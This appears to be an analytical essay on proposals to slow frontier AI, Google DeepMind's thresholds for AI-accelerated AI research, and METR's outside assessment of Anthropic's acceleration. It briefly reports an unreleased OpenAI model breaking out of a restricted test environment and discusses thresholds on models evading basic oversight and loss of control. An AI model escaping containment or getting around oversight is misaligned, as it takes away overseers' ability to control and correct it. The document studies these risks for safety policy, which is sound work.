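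Another doubt is that Hassabis may favor a slowdown because Google has fallen behind and would gain more from one than the companies in front. In July, Google had still not released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro model, and Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that the model's coding performance was not good enough. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) links the August reshuffle to model delays and a run of departures. But a self-interested motive wouldn't make the argument wrong, and Hassabis spoke of a pause in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so he didn't invent the idea to help Google catch up.

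I am more worried about whether Hassabis can speak for Google. He no longer runs Google DeepMind, and an earlier condition he set did not hold. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary, recounts that he sold DeepMind to Google on terms meant to rule out military uses, and that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis came to distrust formal structures after his negotiations with Google. He told Mallaby that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that he had decided to build trust inside the company instead. The standards body would also have a board, which would face the same kind of crunch if it had to decide on a slowdown.

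FINRA's record gives some support to the fear that a body funded by the labs would go easy on them. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who has said that some large brokers find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. The consultancy SLCG looked at FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". It found at least 13 firms that deserved the label, and FINRA had applied it to none. Certification could also put startups at a disadvantage, since they often can't afford the lawyers and security staff it takes and large labs can.

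Hassabis's design has some protection against this through an independent majority on the board, secret tests, an exemption for smaller models and federal oversight. Federal oversight may matter most, because it lets someone outside the industry correct the body when it is too lenient, but the companies have reportedly given it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted a voluntary start as pragmatic, but asked for independent audits and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory. Neither the deadline nor the audits seem likely to have any force without the government.

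China is the hardest problem for any version of the plan. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers. That lead may be short. Kahn describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese officials have also shown little interest in joining, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

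Access to the US market would give the body Hassabis proposes some influence over foreign companies, but none over a model that a state builds for its army. The body would also have trouble with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them once they are public. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months such models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities. If so, a slowdown among the leading labs would delay new dangers at the frontier but would not stop older ones from spreading.

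Sacks and others in Silicon Valley conclude that nobody should slow down, since adversaries would catch up. This is a good argument against slowing down for longer than the lead lasts, but not against using part of the lead. If American companies are six months ahead and spend three of those months on safety, they are still ahead at the end.

By the same arithmetic, a company with a real lead can slow down alone for a while without falling behind, and some kinds of restraint set it back even less. Kahn reports that after an unreleased model broke out of a restricted test environment, OpenAI stopped deploying it and built new safeguards before going further, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. One company can't slow the whole frontier, for the reasons Hassabis gives, but that doesn't justify continuing to use a model it can't control.

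## How close Google's models are to the thresholds, and who can tell

Google's safeguards and Hassabis's coordinated slowdown both depend on someone noticing when AI starts to speed up AI research. Google itself checks its own models for this. Since version 3.0 of the framework, it has been able to use its own record of the speedup as well as tests.

That is sensible up to a point, because nobody outside Google is likely to get more AI research out of Gemini than Google's own researchers. Their daily work also shows things a test can miss, such as whether people trust a model's results enough to build on them.

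The drawback is that Google holds the decisive evidence internally. Outsiders can benchmark released Gemini models, but to find out whether Google's research has sped up, they would also need the scores of unreleased models over time, and records of computing power and staff over the same period to rule out other causes.

Google also decides when to tell anyone. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if it concludes that a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The framework would not require Google to notify any government that a model had passed the acceleration threshold if Google considered its safeguards adequate.

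### Google's verdicts so far

Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, did not reach a CCL in any domain, although some of the capabilities Google tested had grown significantly. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR built and human experts have also attempted. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model did better than its predecessors, but its overall score was still well below the alert threshold.

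On 30 September 2026, Google DeepMind held Gemini 4 Argon back from general release, presenting it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Ginzburg (2026) reported for the Israeli news site ynet that security experts and selected partners got access first. This suggests the main worry was cyber attack. Argon can find and repair security holes by itself, and early access gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same tool.

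ML R&D does not appear to have been among the reasons. Withholding a model from the public would do little to limit automated AI research anyway, because the people best placed to use Argon for that already work at Google.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. It covers ML R&D and misalignment together under the heading "Loss of Control", with assessments against the CCLs and the tracked level in this domain. A broader assessment of ML R&D risks found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. It also found that some components of AI R&D are being automated, but humans remain involved.

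If the first finding is right, Argon had not reached the acceleration threshold, which requires AI progress to have sped up substantially. The second implies that Argon had not reached the automation threshold either, at least if that threshold requires a model that can replace every team that improves AI capabilities. Neither finding is relevant to the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, which depends on whether Argon could get around basic oversight.

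The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the safety report that support the second finding. AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. Code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% of the total in April to 91% in September. But around 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a human.

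These figures are much weaker evidence for the first finding, because the share of code that AI writes does not measure how fast research moves. Experts already disagreed about how to read such signs in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the subject. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

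It is also unclear how much outsiders contributed to the verdict. The safety report's assessments of weapons, cyber attack and manipulation each include a section on independent external testing, but its assessment of the ML R&D thresholds does not. This fits Google's view that it is the best judge of ML R&D, though outside testers may have played some part.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, according to *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) by the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技.

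Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October finding can both be true. A company can release models more often without making faster progress over the year, and Google may have sped up since September, when the code figures end. Google also has reason to tell customers and investors that AI is making it faster, but reason to avoid finding that a model has reached a threshold, because that would oblige it to write a safety case. Still, if AI is a major factor in Google's recent progress, the only real question left about the acceleration threshold is whether the speedup is "substantial", which Google has not defined.

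### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

AI can take over much of a lab's coding without speeding up the lab's overall progress very much. An example with assumed numbers shows how the gain shrinks at each step.

Suppose writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time, and AI makes it ten times faster. The other 70%, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results, takes as long as before. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70 + 3 = 73 hours, so the researcher is 100/73 ≈ 1.37 times as fast.

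Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. In this model, if the supply of computing power doesn't change, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour:

√1.37 ≈ 1.17.

Better algorithms are in turn only one source of AI progress. If they supply half of it, and the other half carries on as before, the overall pace is

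0.5 × 1.17 + 0.5 ≈ 1.09

times what it was. A tenfold speedup in coding has become a 9% speedup in AI progress, which would be very hard to detect.

The same calculation gives quite different results when AI speeds up more of the work:

| Share of research work that AI makes ten times faster | Speed of researchers | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
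| 60% | 2.2x | 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 2.3x | 1.6x |
| 100% | 10x | 3.2x | 2.1x |

Going from 30% to 60% adds about 0.15 to the overall pace. The last 10% adds more than 0.4, because the few tasks that AI can't yet speed up limit the overall pace until the end. So Google's two findings are compatible, but the first is less reassuring than it seems. A laboratory could automate most of its research with little visible effect on its progress, then speed up sharply within a few months.

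Cotra works in the other direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress and estimating how productive researchers would have to be to achieve it. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it, algorithmic progress would have to be about two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to be four to nine times as productive. This requirement grows over time because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that researchers at a company that has kept up a doubled pace for several months would now have to be about ten times as productive as they were without AI.

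### An outside look at Anthropic

Anthropic may already be such a company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

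The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence for them.

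Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, close to the tenfold figure that Cotra reaches by a separate route. This is only mild support for a large effect, because people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. The acceleration is also clearer in unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump and otherwise steady progress, but not once internal models are included. Even well-informed outsiders had expected less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

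This shows that a leading developer can roughly double its pace while outsiders see little sign of it. It doesn't show that Google has sped up too. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in its research or have better models for it, and the lower figure of 1.4x when other companies are included suggests that the rest of the field may have accelerated less.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that the speedup from AI was significant but below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was accurate on that indicator, but "about 2" would have told readers more. The word "significant" in Google's October finding is even less precise than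 "a factor of 2".

### Why confirmation comes late

Google's acceleration threshold depends on progress having already sped up, so Google can confirm it only by comparing the pace before and after, which takes months of results. If a company's pace doubles on 1 January and the company needs six months to confirm it, by then it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. Six months may not be enough. METR looked at about a year of faster progress at Anthropic, with unusual access, and its estimate still ranged from almost no acceleration to almost a tripling.

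Something like this may have happened already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic was moving at twice the old pace, it would have made more than seven months' worth of progress in between. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so the delay probably did no harm, but a similar delay with a more capable model might.

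A threshold can be worded to give earlier warning. Anthropic's policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. The threshold is met when Anthropic either observes that pace or expects it. Google's wording does not cover expected progress, so the company relies on its alert threshold for warning.

The tests that feed into alert thresholds are becoming less useful, however. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continues for another year, the horizon will grow by a factor of

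2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Testers would then have to pay a skilled person for seven weeks to get one human result for comparison. The tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have answers that testers can check, while much of research consists of deciding what is worth trying. A model could do very well on such tests and still be a poor research director, or the tests could stop registering improvement just when it matters most.

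The framework ties the full assessment it requires to external release. If researchers first used a new model internally for six months, the assessment could come well after the model had begun to accelerate AI research.

Developers have started to look for measures that give earlier warning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed that AI companies use this measure to set common limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

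Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, before anyone has used the model for research. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Automated AI research needs those skills, so a company could stay within a limit on loss and still train a much better AI researcher.

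Outsiders can't easily judge progress from computing power either. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing power behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high.

Anthropic has also proposed measuring how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's current figures and announces plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to internal data. Google's code figures are a start on the first measure, but they leave out choosing experiments and judging results. A figure for the whole research process would be more useful, because it can rise well before overall progress does.
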